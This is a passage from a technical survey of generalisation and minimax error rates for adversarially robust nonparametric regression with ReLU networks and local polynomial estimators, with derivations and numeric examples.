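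The enlarged sample depends on the observed inputs, so it can't be used directly in the proof of Lemma 10, which needs a cover fixed in advance. A grid over the whole cube solves this. If two networks with Lipschitz constant K differ by at most u at every grid point, and every point of the cube is within τ of the grid, then they differ by at most u + 2Kτ everywhere. This gives a sup-norm cover without any limit on individual weights. With τ = 0.01 and ten inputs, the grid has 50^10 ≈ 10^17 points, only ten times as many as the enlarged sample has for a million observations.

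K can be very large in Lemma 10. With ten inputs, a million observations, δ = 1/n and K = n, the logarithmic factor is about 300 instead of 28, which makes the complexity term about eleven times larger but does not change the power of n. As with bounded weights, f° must also satisfy the limit.

The table compares the covers, where λ is again the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

| Cover | Accurate at | Limit on the networks | Order of log N(δ) | Controls worst-case losses |
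|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | n points | none | W²L²·log(WL)·log(n/δ) | no |
| Rounded weights | the whole cube | weights at most b | S·(L·log(bW) + log(1/δ)) | yes |
| Enlarged sample | nM points | Lipschitz constant at most K | W²L²·log(WL)·log(nM/δ) | yes, up to λKτ |

### Adversarial Rademacher complexity, 2018 to 2024

The idea of enlarging the sample comes from research on classification, where the aim was to bound the generalisation gap under attack. This gap is the difference between the average worst-case loss on fresh data and the average on the training sample. The usual tool is the Rademacher complexity,

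mean over random signs σᵢ of the largest value, over f in the class, of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ·loss(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ),

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how well the losses of some function in the class can match pure noise. The expected generalisation gap is at most twice the expected complexity. The adversarial Rademacher complexity uses the worst-case loss within distance r of Xᵢ instead.

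In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) trace this research to 2018, when Khim and Loh, and Yin, Kannan and Bartlett, independently extended Rademacher complexity to adversarial attacks. For linear functions, the worst-case loss has an explicit formula, as in linear regression, so the usual methods apply. Deep networks have no such formula, so early work bounded the complexity of a substitute loss that contains no maximum. This leaves the true worst-case loss without a bound.

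Bounds for the true loss of deep networks followed in 2022. Xiao and coauthors covered the weight matrices, and Mustafa, Lei and Kloft covered the networks on the enlarged sample. Both bounds were larger than the best bound without an attack, the first by a factor that grew with the width and the second by a factor that grew with the number of inputs, d. The dependence on d is expected, because the grid's log M is proportional to d and the Rademacher bound takes the square root of the log covering number, which gives a factor of √d.

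The 2024 paper removes these factors, apart from logarithms. Xiao and colleagues build, for each layer, one finite set of weight matrices that serves every perturbed input at once. They call its size the uniform covering number. Imaizumi uses the same name for the largest of the separate covers, which lacks this property. For ReLU networks and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, their bound on the gap is of order

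(R · s₁⋯s_L / √n) · (Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

up to logarithms and a term for the confidence level. Here sᵢ bounds how much the i-th weight matrix can stretch a vector, aᵢ bounds the sum of its absolute entries, and R is the largest Euclidean length of a perturbed input. The attack affects only R. Moving each of ten coordinates by up to 0.1 increases the length of an input by at most 0.32, so the bound under attack is close to the bound without one.

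This does not apply directly to nonparametric regression. The networks in the theorem have no shifts, and a ReLU network without shifts satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), so it cannot approximate a general smooth function. The product s₁⋯s_L can also be very large in a deep network. A bound on the generalisation gap also does not include the approximation error. Liu and colleagues point out that all the earlier work they review on adversarial generalisation omits this error, in effect assuming that the target function is itself a network. Their analysis combines the enlarged sample with an approximation bound for networks of limited Lipschitz constant, where the approximation error decreases as K grows.

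## Excess risk bounds for networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Limiting how steep a network can be makes it harder to fit f*, so the limit on the Lipschitz constant affects both halves of an error bound. Liu and colleagues analyze this for ordinary adversarial training, which uses the raw outcomes Yᵢ and no pilot estimate. They evaluate the fitted network by its adversarial excess risk, which compares it with the best function under the same attack, not with f*. They assume that the adversary can move every coordinate by up to r and that β is at least 1.

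### The weight-norm product

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard in general, so theorists use an upper bound that they can read off the weights. For each unit, add up the absolute values of its incoming weights and its shift, and let aᵢ be the largest such sum in layer i. The final layer has no shift, and its sum is a_L. The weight-norm product is

max(a₀, 1) · max(a₁, 1) ⋯ max(a_{L−1}, 1) · a_L.

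If each input to layer i changes by at most t, each output changes by at most aᵢt, because the ReLU never enlarges a change. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the aᵢ over all layers. Liu and colleagues train only over networks for which this product is at most K.

This limit ties the outcome risk to the ordinary risk, which is the expected loss without an attack. If the loss changes by at most λ times the change in the prediction, then

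ordinary risk ≤ outcome risk ≤ ordinary risk + λKr.

### Generalisation against approximation

Let f_r be the function in the Hölder class with the smallest outcome risk at radius r. The excess of f̂ over f_r is the sum of three differences:

1. the outcome risk of f̂ minus its average worst-case loss on the training sample,
2. that average minus the same average for f_r,
3. the average for f_r minus its outcome risk.

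Difference 1 is the generalisation error. The enlarged-sample cover bounds it by WL/√n + Kr/n, ignoring logarithms, where the Kr/n term comes from the grid. Difference 2 is at most λ times the approximation error, because f̂ does at least as well on the sample as the network closest to f_r, and the worst-case losses of two functions differ by at most λ times their sup-norm distance. Difference 3 concerns a single fixed function and is typically of order 1/√n. Liu and colleagues bound it over the whole Hölder class, which gives a larger term than necessary, but that term never determines the final rate.

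For the approximation error they rely on Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*. It is at most of order K^(−β/(d+1)), provided that the width W is at least of order K^((2d+β)/(2d+2)) and the depth exceeds a constant. Altogether,

adversarial excess risk ≲ WL/√n + Kr/n + K^(−β/(d+1)),

where ≲ hides constants and logarithms. A larger K reduces the last term but requires a wider network, which increases the first. With the smallest permitted width and constant depth, the two are equal at K = n^((d+1)/(2d+3β)). This gives the paper's Theorem 2:

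adversarial excess risk ≲ n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + r·n^(−(d+3β−1)/(2d+3β)).

On the unit cube r is at most 1, so the second term is always smaller than the first.

### A faster rate for the squared loss at tiny radii

Theorem 2 also covers the squared loss if outcomes and predictions are bounded. Theorem 3 gives a faster rate when r is very small. It exploits the fact that f* minimises the ordinary squared loss, so a network at sup-norm distance Φ from f* has an ordinary risk of at most σ² + Φ². The approximation error now enters squared. But the proof has to pass from the outcome risk of that network to its ordinary risk, which costs λKr. The terms to balance are

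WL/√n + K^(−2β/(d+1)) + Kr,

and with K = n^((d+1)/(2d+5β)) the result is

adversarial excess risk ≲ n^(−2β/(2d+5β)) + r·n^((d+1)/(2d+5β)).

The same bound holds for the mean squared error of f̂. The second term is harmless as long as r is at most n^(−(d+2β+1)/(2d+5β)).

The table gives the values for a million observations of four inputs with β = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | K | WL | Leading term | Term with r |
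|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz loss (Theorem 2) | 530 | 280 | 0.28 | 0.0005·r |
| Squared loss (Theorem 3) | 200 | 120 | 0.12 | 200·r |
| Standard rate, no attack | no limit | 100 | 0.01 | none |

The squared-loss bound reaches 0.01 only with about ten trillion observations and r below about 0.0006. An attack of that size is very small compared with the distance from a typical input to its nearest neighbour, which is about 0.03, and it changes the value of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 by at most 0.0006. Above r ≈ 0.0008, Theorem 2 gives the better bound. At r = 0.05, Theorem 3 gives about 10, while Theorem 2 still gives 0.28.

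Theorem 3 also has one factor of log n in this example, which raises 0.12 to about 1.6. By comparison, if outcomes lie between −1 and 1, predicting zero everywhere has a mean squared error of at most 1. *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same work, allows unbounded outcomes with exponentially decaying tails, but its bound then has at least four factors of log n, which multiply to about 36,000 at this sample size.

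### What converges when the radius is fixed

By Theorem 2 the adversarial excess risk tends to zero even if r stays fixed. The corresponding bound on the ordinary excess risk does not. It comes from the chain

ordinary risk of f̂ ≤ outcome risk of f̂ ≤ outcome risk of f_r + a vanishing term ≤ outcome risk of f* + the same term,

and the outcome risk of f* can exceed its ordinary risk by up to λ·Lip(f*)·r, where Lip(f*) is the Lipschitz constant of f*. Hence

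ordinary excess risk ≲ n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + r.

More data shrinks only the first term. Unlike the ordinary benchmark, the benchmark in the adversarial excess risk already includes the harm done by the attack. In the earlier example, the flattened line has a lower outcome risk than f* at r = 0.05. A network that approaches such a function can therefore have a vanishing adversarial excess risk while its mean squared error stays near 0.0075.

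In that example the lasting error is of order r^(3/2), so the bound of order r is not tight there. An upper bound cannot prove that adversarial robustness hurts accuracy, but the flattened line shows that it does for some f*. The first version of the paper put the bound under the heading "Adversarial robustness can hurt accuracy", and Liu and colleagues gave it a neutral heading in the journal version. Both versions say that a full account of the trade-off also needs lower bounds.

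Two other corollaries use the same inequalities. If only the adversary's average move is limited, as measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the excess risk bound contains Kr in place of Kr/n. With K ≈ 530, Kr exceeds 1 once r is above about 0.002. For binary classification with a loss such as the hinge loss, Liu and colleagues bound the excess probability of error under attack by n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + r. This bound requires the probability of each label to stay a fixed distance from one half, and some function in the Hölder class to attain the smallest possible ordinary risk for that loss.

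### Is the slower exponent a cost of robustness?

Liu and colleagues conjecture that the minimax risk under attack cannot attain the standard rate and that it varies with r, but they leave open whether their upper bound is tight. Several comparisons suggest that the exponent in Theorem 3 is mostly an artifact of the proof.

For least-squares regression without an attack, Jiao and colleagues obtain a mean squared error of order n^(−β/(d+2β+1)) with norm-constrained networks. This is 0.14 in the example, whereas Theorem 3 gives 0.12 even with an attack of tiny radius. Theorem 3 has the better exponent whenever β is below 2. An attack cannot make estimation easier, so the difference must come from the proofs. Jiao and colleagues bound the generalisation error through K alone, which allows networks of any width but gives a looser bound for narrow ones.

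A limit on the Lipschitz constant need not slow estimation either. Because β is at least 1, f* has some Lipschitz constant B. Any estimator that attains the standard rate can be replaced with the closest function, in mean squared distance, whose Lipschitz constant is at most B. Such functions form a convex set containing f*, so the new estimator is no farther from f* than the original and keeps the standard rate. Its adversarial excess risk is at most its mean squared error plus λBr. With B = 1, λ = 4 and r = 0.0006, this bound is about 0.012 in the example, a tenth of what Theorem 3 gives. The replacement is not a practical method, because it requires knowing B and the distribution of the inputs and does not produce a network. But it shows that robustness does not require the slower exponent at the radii where Theorem 3 is useful in this example. The conjecture therefore fails for such small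 r if it is meant to cover all estimators.

The rate is slower for two reasons. First, the complexity term is larger. With S = W²L², as in the least-squares calculation, Liu and colleagues' generalisation error is √(S/n), whereas the least-squares proof obtains S/n by absorbing the distance between f̂ and f° into the other terms. Second, the approximation error in Jiao and colleagues' construction is of order S^(−β/(2d+β)), which shrinks more slowly as S grows than the S^(−β/d) for unrestricted networks. The next table shows the rate that each combination would give for the squared loss, with r small enough to ignore.

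| Approximation error | Complexity term | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| norm-constrained | √(S/n) | n^(−2β/(2d+5β)) | 0.12 |
| norm-constrained | S/n | n^(−2β/(2d+3β)) | 0.08 |
| unrestricted | √(S/n) | n^(−2β/(d+4β)) | 0.03 |
| unrestricted | S/n | n^(−2β/(d+2β)) | 0.01 |

When β is below d, as is usual with many inputs, improving the approximation helps more than improving the complexity term. The complexity term matters more for very smooth functions. It is also less clear how much the complexity term can be improved at a fixed radius, because the absorbing step relies on properties of the squared loss that the worst-case squared loss may lack.

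### Why the approximation bounds were weak

Jiao and colleagues cover the cube with a grid of spacing h. Around each grid point they place a hat function, which equals 1 at the point and falls to 0 at distance h, and multiply it by a Taylor polynomial of f*. The sum of these pieces is within order h^β of f*. Each hat has slope 1/h, and the grid has about h^(−d) points. When a network sums the pieces, their norms add up in its weight-norm product, so K grows to order h^(−(d+1)).

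Most of this is an artefact of the product, because the bound on K has to account for every piece at once. At any input at most 2^d hats are nonzero, and for a Lipschitz f* the slopes of neighbouring pieces largely cancel, so the sum is about as steep as f*, however fine the grid. In the example, K = 200 allows a spacing of only 0.35, which when squared gives the 0.12 in Theorem 3. The best window for least squares has side 0.1, which would require K = 100,000.

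Multiplication is another difficulty. A ReLU network can multiply two numbers if it can compute squares, and the usual way to approximate x² on [0,1] is to subtract increasingly fine sawtooth functions from x. The error falls exponentially with depth, but the teeth get steeper at every level. For an error of one in a million, the bound on the weight-norm product is about 360. Jiao and colleagues instead write x² as the integral of 2·max(x − b, 0) over b and approximate the integral by a sum of k terms. This keeps the product at 3 for any accuracy, but the error is 1/(2k²), so their networks need a lot of width. An error of one in a million takes about 700 units.

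They also prove that if d exceeds 2β, the approximation error of any construction is at least of order (K√L)^(−2β/(d−2β)), whatever the width. The proof uses Rademacher complexity to show that networks with a small K√L cannot follow many independent up-or-down patterns on a grid, whereas some functions in the Hölder class can. So at fixed K and L, extra width eventually stops helping. But the bound is far from matching their construction. With four inputs and β = 1, it would allow an error of 0.1 at K√L = 10, while their construction uses K = 100,000. The bound also does not rule out networks that become more accurate with depth at fixed K.

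*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) extended both the upper and lower bounds to activation functions other than the ReLU, using the same strategy of local Taylor polynomials and Rademacher complexity.

### A less wasteful product

Shi, Chen, Huang and Wang showed in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* that depth does help at a fixed norm budget if f* is smooth enough. They begin by changing the product. Consider the tent function

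1/2 − max(x − 1/2, 0) − max(1/2 − x, 0),

which rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back again. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its weight-norm product is 3. A common alternative multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. This gives 2. Applying the tent ten times in a row yields the same function as applying it once, but the spectral norm product is then 1,024.

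Both products allow for the two hidden units being active together, which never happens because their inputs are exact opposites, so at most one is positive. The split spectral norm product excludes such combinations. In each layer, it restricts the weight matrix to the rows and columns of sets of units that contain no opposite pair, and takes the largest resulting spectral norm. Multiplying these norms over the layers still gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the tent, this bound is exactly 1, for one copy or for ten.

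### Avoiding steep pieces

The new product would not help if the network contained genuinely steep parts, as the standard constructions do. Shi and colleagues remove three kinds.

The network for squaring still uses the sawtooth method, but divides the i-th sawtooth by 2^i so that its slopes are always 1 or −1. To combine two rescaled sawtooth functions, the network multiplies its intermediate value by a power of 2 and later divides it by the same power, so the two factors cancel in the split product. A network of width 3 and depth D then approximates x² to within 2^(−D), so 20 layers are enough for an error of one in a million. The split product is at most √(2e) ≈ 2.33, which could not be much smaller because x² has slope 2 at x = 1.

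The joins between local polynomials can also make the network steep. Many constructions select the right polynomial with near-vertical steps, and Jiao and colleagues use hat functions of slope 1/h. Shi and colleagues treat each hat function and the Taylor term it multiplies as a single product. Within distance h of a grid point, a Taylor term of order j is at most h^j, which offsets the slope of the hat function. Summed over all grid points, the norm bound is of order h^(j−d−1), which stays constant or shrinks as h decreases if j is at least d + 1.

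Terms of order zero, which contain the values of f* at the grid points, have no small factor. The network builds them up from a coarse grid, halving the spacing repeatedly and adding only a correction each time. With one input, the correction at a new midpoint is the value of f* there minus the average of its values at the two neighbouring grid points. If β = 2, the correction is of order h², and a hat of that height and width h has slope of order h. The slopes at spacings 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on therefore add up to at most a constant, however many times the spacing is halved. Terms of order 1 to d need both methods.

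The result holds for β > d/2 + 1. With fixed width and a fixed split product, the approximation error at depth L is of order L^(−β/d), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work on shallow networks, which the paper attributes to Yang and Zhou, also kept the norm budget fixed for smooth functions, but its error bound falls no faster than W^(−(d+3)/(2d)), even for functions with many more derivatives.

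Unrestricted networks do better still and reach L^(−2β/d), because they pack many Taylor coefficients into the digits of a few weights. Unpacking the digits requires very steep functions, so Shi and colleagues cannot use the trick. They do not need it for regression, because their class of networks is also smaller. At fixed width and norm, the logarithm of its sup-norm covering number grows like L instead of L². The squared approximation error and the complexity term are then

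L^(−2β/d) + L/n,

which is the window formula again, with L in the place of the number of windows. The best depth is of order n^(d/(2β+d)), and the standard rate follows.

### Penalised least squares

A statistician does not know in advance which norm budget f* requires. Shi and colleagues therefore impose no limit and add a penalty instead. Their estimator minimises

average of (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² + ν · (split product of f)

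over all ReLU networks of a fixed width and a depth that grows with n. The weight ν is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d))·(log n)^(4β/(2β+d)). For noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, they prove that the expected mean squared error is at most of this same order, and that the expected split product stays below a constant. So the expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded too, although the network becomes deeper and the penalty weight tends to zero.

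The penalty works because ν is of the same order as the statistical error. Some network of the same depth is close to f* and has a split product below a constant. The fitted network can have a larger product only if it fits the sample correspondingly better. Fitting the noise can improve the fit only by order ν, up to the growth in complexity that the penalty itself limits, so a product much larger than the constant would raise the penalty by more than it improved the fit.

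For a million observations of four inputs with β = 4, the standard rate is 0.0001, and the logarithmic factor raises it to about 0.004. Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues gives 0.019 before its own logarithmic factors, which are much larger. The new theorem requires β above 3 for four inputs and above 6 for ten, so it does not cover the earlier example with β = 1. It also assumes that the optimiser finds an exact minimum, and a statistician must know β to choose the depth and the penalty.

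Robustness then follows without any adversarial training. Suppose the adversary may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. The prediction changes by at most r times the split product, and adding this to the ordinary error gives

fixed-truth risk ≤ C · (n^(−2β/(2β+d))·(log n)^(4β/(2β+d)) + r²)

in expectation, for every r. The straight line has already shown that a term of order r² can be unavoidable. Theorem 3 has r multiplied by a growing power of n instead. In the example with β = 4, the attack term r² stays below the statistical term for r up to about 0.06, if C is the same for both. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound for inputs that are themselves estimates, such as features computed by another model. If these have a mean squared error of δ², both in training and in prediction, the penalised network's error grows only by a term of order δ².

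Unlike the slope penalty implicit in ordinary adversarial training at a fixed radius, this penalty shrinks to zero as fast as f* can be learned, so f̂ converges to f*.

The new construction can also improve the bound for adversarial training itself, though neither paper takes this step. Suppose training runs over bounded networks whose split product is below a suitable constant. A sup-norm cover controls their worst-case losses at any radius, so the generalisation error is of order √(L/n). For a Lipschitz loss, the approximation error adds L^(−β/d). Balancing the two gives an adversarial excess risk of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors and at any fixed r. This is the square root of the standard rate. With four inputs, β = 4 and a million observations, the new rate is 0.01, compared with 0.06 from Theorem 2. The remaining gap to the standard rate comes from the square root in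 the complexity term.

### Simulations

Shi and colleagues compared the penalised estimator with plain least squares on three smooth regression functions with one or two inputs, at four noise levels. All networks had width 8 and between 2 and 10 hidden layers, and they chose the depth and the penalty using a validation set. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the prediction per unit of input change, using steps of 0.005 from a fine grid of points.

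With 500 observations and 100 repetitions, the penalty lowered the average sensitivity in all 24 settings, by between 31 and 75 per cent. For a product of two cosines with the strongest noise, the average sensitivity fell from 31.7 to 8.1, compared with 6.3 for the true function. Plain least squares had a slightly smaller mean squared error in most settings with one input, but the penalised network was more accurate in all 12 settings with two inputs, by up to 26 per cent.

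When f* was a sum of sine waves with two inputs, the penalised network was flatter than f* at every noise level. At the strongest noise, the network's sensitivity was 2.4, while that of f* was 3.6. Some of the gain in stability therefore comes from flattening real features of f*, much as in adversarial training. The experiments measured steepness and clean error but did not include attacks or an adversarially trained network, so they do not show which of the two methods gives the smaller error under attack.

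## The minimax cost of robustness

An upper bound for one training method can grow with r only because its proof is loose. Showing how much an attack must increase the error of any estimator requires a lower bound. Peng and Yang proved one for the sup-norm in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to errors averaged over the inputs, which covers the fixed-truth risk. In both papers, they also construct estimators that match the lower bound, which determines the minimax rate.

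### The two-term rate

Over β-smooth functions, the minimax fixed-truth risk is of order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + r^(2·min(1,β)).

The first term is the standard rate. The second is of order ω(r)², the square of the largest change in a β-smooth function within distance r. The 2025 theorem also covers the mean of |f̂(x') − f*(X)|^q for any q ≥ 1, with q replacing 2 in the numerator of the first term's exponent and in the exponent of r. For the sup-norm risk, the expected error is of order (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) + r^min(1,β).

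The theorem assumes that the input density lies between two positive constants on the whole cube and that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The adversary may move each input x to any point in a set A(x). The upper bound requires only two things of this set, that it contains x and that none of its points is further than r from x.

The lower bound also requires a single direction along which the adversary can move every input by up to a fixed positive fraction of r, except where the boundary of the cube prevents it. Without this condition, the adversary might be able to move only the inputs in one tiny region, and the average damage could be negligible even though the largest move is r. The usual attacks all satisfy the condition. The perturbation sets may differ from input to input, and they need not be convex or have full dimension. An adversary who can change only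 one coordinate by r therefore does as much harm, up to a constant, as one who can move the input by r in any direction.

### One reported input, two possible originals

The second term is unavoidable because an attack destroys information about the original input. Suppose the estimator receives x', and two possible originals x₁ and x₂ both lie within r of it. The estimator returns a single number, but the correct answers are f*(x₁) and f*(x₂), so its error on at least one of them is at least |f*(x₁) − f*(x₂)|/2. Knowing f* does not help, because x' does not determine which input was the original.

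For the straight line, this argument already gives a fixed-truth risk of at least r², which is the second term when β ≥ 1. For β < 1, we can use a zigzag function instead. Let f* depend only on the first coordinate, rising linearly from 0 to H over a distance of 2r, falling back to 0 over the next 2r, and repeating. If H = B(2r)^β, this function is β-smooth with constant B. Let the inputs be uniform on the cube, and assume that the zigzag completes a whole number of periods across it.

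Now pair each x on a rising stretch with x + 2r on the falling stretch that follows, where f* equals H − f*(x). The adversary can move both to x + r. Whatever the estimator returns there, the two squared errors average at least (H − 2f*(x))²/4. Since f*(x) is uniform between 0 and H, averaging over the pairs gives

fixed-truth risk ≥ H²/12 = B²(2r)^(2β)/12.

This lower bound holds for every estimator and every sample size. The standard rate is also a lower bound, because the adversary can leave the inputs unchanged. The minimax risk is therefore at least the larger of the two terms, which is at least half their sum.

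For the sup-norm, the argument gives the exact answer when f* is known. Let M and m be the largest and smallest values of f* among the originals that could have produced x'. The worst error at x' is then

|f̂(x') − (M + m)/2| + (M − m)/2.

The best answer is the midrange (M + m)/2, and the smallest possible worst-case error is half the largest value of M − m over all x'. This suggests a practical estimator, which Peng and Yang call the adversarial plug-in, that first computes an ordinary estimate of f* and then returns, at each x', the midrange of that estimate over the possible originals. Using an estimate instead of f* changes the midrange by at most the estimate's sup-norm error.

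Write a for the minimax sup-norm risk without an attack, and b for the largest half-swing of any function in the class. Then

max(a, b) ≤ minimax sup-norm risk under attack ≤ a + b.

The two sides differ by at most a factor of two. This holds for any class of functions, smooth or not, and any set of perturbations that the adversary may add to every input. For example, if the class contains a function with a jump, b is at least half the height of the jump, however weak the attack is.

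Taking the midrange improves only the constant, because the largest change in f* within distance r is at most twice the largest half-swing. Peng and Yang compared the methods in simulations with two inputs. In one, with 200 observations and f* equal to the distance from the centre of the square, the midrange lowered the adversarial risk of a local linear fit by 19 per cent, while a ridge penalty on the local slopes, which imitates adversarial training, lowered it by less than 1 per cent. Such a penalty limits the variation within each local fit but not the differences between neighbouring fits, which the adversary can also exploit.

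### The Fano argument

Peng and Yang's own proof for averaged errors is longer and uses Fano's inequality, which concerns guessing which of J possibilities produced the data. If the data carry at most about half of the log J units of information needed to identify the right one, every method guesses wrong with probability of roughly one half or more.

The inequality makes the bump argument for the standard rate more precise. Adding small bumps to a base function f₀ in J different patterns gives J functions that all lie at a root mean squared distance of about ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)) from f₀ and from one another. The sample carries information of order nε² about which of them is true, and the construction makes log J exceed this. So for every estimator, at least one of the J functions produces an error of order ε with probability at least one half.

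The base function f₀ can be zero when there is no attack, but a flat f₀ cannot produce the term in r, because the adversary has nothing to exploit in an estimate close to it. Peng and Yang therefore choose an f₀ that varies. For β ≤ 1, f₀ repeats a pattern of length 8r, in which it stays flat, rises by an amount of order r^β, stays flat again and falls, each over a distance of 2r. For β > 1, f₀ rises smoothly once across the cube.

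Under the main lemma, any function g whose root mean squared distance from f₀ is at most a small multiple of r^min(1,β) must itself vary by order r^min(1,β) within the adversary's reach, on average over the inputs. The flat stretches of f₀ matter because if f₀ had sharp peaks instead, g could cut them off while staying very close to f₀ in mean squared distance.

An estimate far from f₀ has a large error even without an attack. An estimate close to f₀ must vary, and the fixed-truth risk is at least the mean of w², where w is half the range of the estimate within distance r. In both cases the risk is at least of order r^(2·min(1,β)). Like the pairing argument, this step proves the term in r without Fano's inequality, because it uses only the base function. The J functions are needed only for the standard term, which was already known.

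### An estimator that attains the rate

For the upper bound, recall that

fixed-truth risk ≤ 2 · moving-truth risk + 2 · ω(r)².

The moving-truth risk never exceeds the squared sup-norm error, so any estimator with the best sup-norm rate has a fixed-truth risk of order (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)) + r^(2·min(1,β)). Peng and Yang noted this in 2024 but did not know whether the logarithm was necessary. A small sup-norm error requires the noise to be small in all windows at once, but an adversary who starts from X can reach only the windows within distance r.

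The estimator in the 2025 paper takes advantage of this. It works as follows.

1. Divide the cube into cells with sides of order h.
2. For each cell, fit a polynomial by weighted least squares to the observations within h of the cell's centre. Its degree must be at least the largest integer strictly below β.
3. Use this one polynomial to predict everywhere in the cell.

This estimator fits one polynomial per cell, whereas classical local polynomial estimators refit at every point x. The worst error over a continuum of perturbed inputs therefore depends on finitely many fitted coefficients. If a window has too few or badly placed observations, the estimator adds a small ridge term to the least-squares equations, or returns 0 when the window is empty. This keeps such rare samples from dominating the expected risk.

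The adversary can reach at most about (2r/h + 2)^d cells, which leads to the bound

moving-truth risk ≤ C · [ h^(2β) + (1 + log(1 + r/h))/(n·h^d) ].

Peng and Yang set h to the larger of r and the standard window side n^(−1/(2β+d)). Then r/h is at most 1, so the logarithm is at most a constant, and the two-term rate follows. With a million observations, four inputs and β = 1, the standard side is 0.1. An attack of radius 0.2 doubles the side to 0.2, and the window then contains 1,600 observations instead of 100.

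The paper's bound implies that the standard window attains the same rate as the wider one under a strong attack, although the paper states that such an attack requires the wider window. The logarithm exceeds a constant only when r is larger than h, and then the attack term r^(2·min(1,β)) outgrows the logarithmic term. In the example with r = 0.2 and C = 1, the standard window gives a bound of about 0.03 on the moving-truth risk, while the attack term is 0.04. The wider window also reduces accuracy on clean inputs. With constants set to 1, its squared bias alone is 0.04, compared with a total mean squared error of 0.02 for the standard window. A statistician may still prefer the wider window for its constants, but can attain the rate without it, and so without knowing r.

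The smoothness β still matters because the standard window depends on it. Peng and Yang handle unknown smoothness with Lepski's method, which chooses a window separately for each cell by comparing each window's fit with the fits from all smaller windows. While the window is small enough, its bias is below the noise, and the fits differ by at most about √(log n/(n·h'^d)), where h' is the side of the smaller window. Once the window is too wide, its bias makes the fits differ by more. The method therefore selects the widest window whose fit stays within this tolerance of the fit from every smaller window. With a million observations and β known to be at most 4, Peng and Yang's grid has 92 candidate windows.

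The resulting estimator uses neither β nor r, and its fixed-truth risk is of order

(log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)) + r^(2·min(1,β)).

The logarithm therefore returns when β is unknown. In the example with β = 2, the first term rises from 0.001 to 0.0037. Whether every adaptive estimator must have this extra logarithm is an open question. For the ordinary mean squared error, other methods adapt without a logarithm, but for the error at a single point the logarithm is unavoidable. The fixed-truth risk lies between these cases because it depends on the error in a neighbourhood of each input. For the sup-norm, adaptation does not worsen the rate, which already contains the logarithm.

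### The critical radius

The attack dominates once its term exceeds the standard rate. The two are equal at

r = n^(−1/(2β+d)) for β ≤ 1, and r = n^(−β/(2β+d)) for β > 1.

An attack below this critical radius leaves the minimax rate unchanged. The table gives values for a million observations with four inputs each, with every constant set to 1. The last column is the sample size at which an attack of radius 0.05 starts to dominate.

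| Smoothness β | Standard rate | Critical radius | Attack term at r = 0.05 | Sample size at which r = 0.05 is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.05 | 3.2 million |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 64 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0025 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 8,000 |

The critical radius is largest at β = 1. Below β = 1, greater smoothness reduces the harm from an attack faster than it reduces the statistical error. Above β = 1, the attack term stays at r² while the statistical error keeps falling, so weaker attacks become noticeable. Smoother problems are still not more vulnerable in absolute terms, since at r = 0.05 the total risk is lower for β = 4 than for β = 1.

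Beyond the sample size in the last column, more data hardly reduce the risk, because the attack term does not depend on n. When the input dimension d is large, the statistical error exceeds the effect of almost any attack. For d = 100 and β = 1, a million observations give a critical radius of 0.87, but only because the standard rate is 0.76, which is too large to be useful.

The direction of the attack matters if f* is smoother in some directions than in others. Peng and Yang (2024) let f* have smoothness βⱼ of at most 1 in coordinate j, and allow the adversary a total range rⱼ in that coordinate. The attack term in the sup-norm rate is the largest of the rⱼ^βⱼ, while the statistical term depends on the harmonic mean of the βⱼ. For example, suppose β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 1/2. A range of 0.01 in the first coordinate contributes 0.01 to the error, but the same range in the second contributes 0.1.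 If the smoothness were 2/3, the harmonic mean, in both coordinates, the same range in either would contribute 0.046. In simulations with f*(x₁, x₂) = √x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.5, which is less smooth in x₁, an attack mainly along x₁ did much more damage than an equally large one mainly along x₂.

### The extra term vanishes when the truth moves

The two-originals argument does not apply to the moving-truth risk. An estimator that receives x' should now return f*(x'), so it does not matter where x' came from. Using the standard window in the bound for the piecewise polynomial estimator gives

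moving-truth risk ≤ C · n^(−2β/(2β+d)) · (1 + log(1 + r/h)).

No power of r remains in the bound. The moving-truth risk is also at least the mean squared error, so at every radius its minimax rate is the standard rate up to a logarithmic factor. If r is at most h, this factor disappears. If the adversary can reach the whole cube from every input, the risk equals the squared sup-norm error, for which Stone showed that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

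In the example with β = 1, an attack of radius 0.3 contributes 0.09 to the rate for the fixed-truth risk, but for the moving-truth risk it only multiplies the standard rate of 0.01 by about 2.4. The attack's polynomial contribution to the rate therefore comes entirely from holding the correct answer fixed while the input moves.

### Must robustness hurt accuracy?

Peng and Yang's lower bound proves that every estimator makes larger errors under a strong attack than on clean inputs, at least for some f*. This differs from the claim that robustness hurts accuracy, which means that a robust estimator must do worse than a fragile one on clean inputs.

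Over Hölder classes, this is false at the level of rates. If an estimate has sup-norm error e, then at every radius

- its mean squared error is at most e²,
- its moving-truth risk is at most e², and
- its fixed-truth risk is at most (e + ω(r))².

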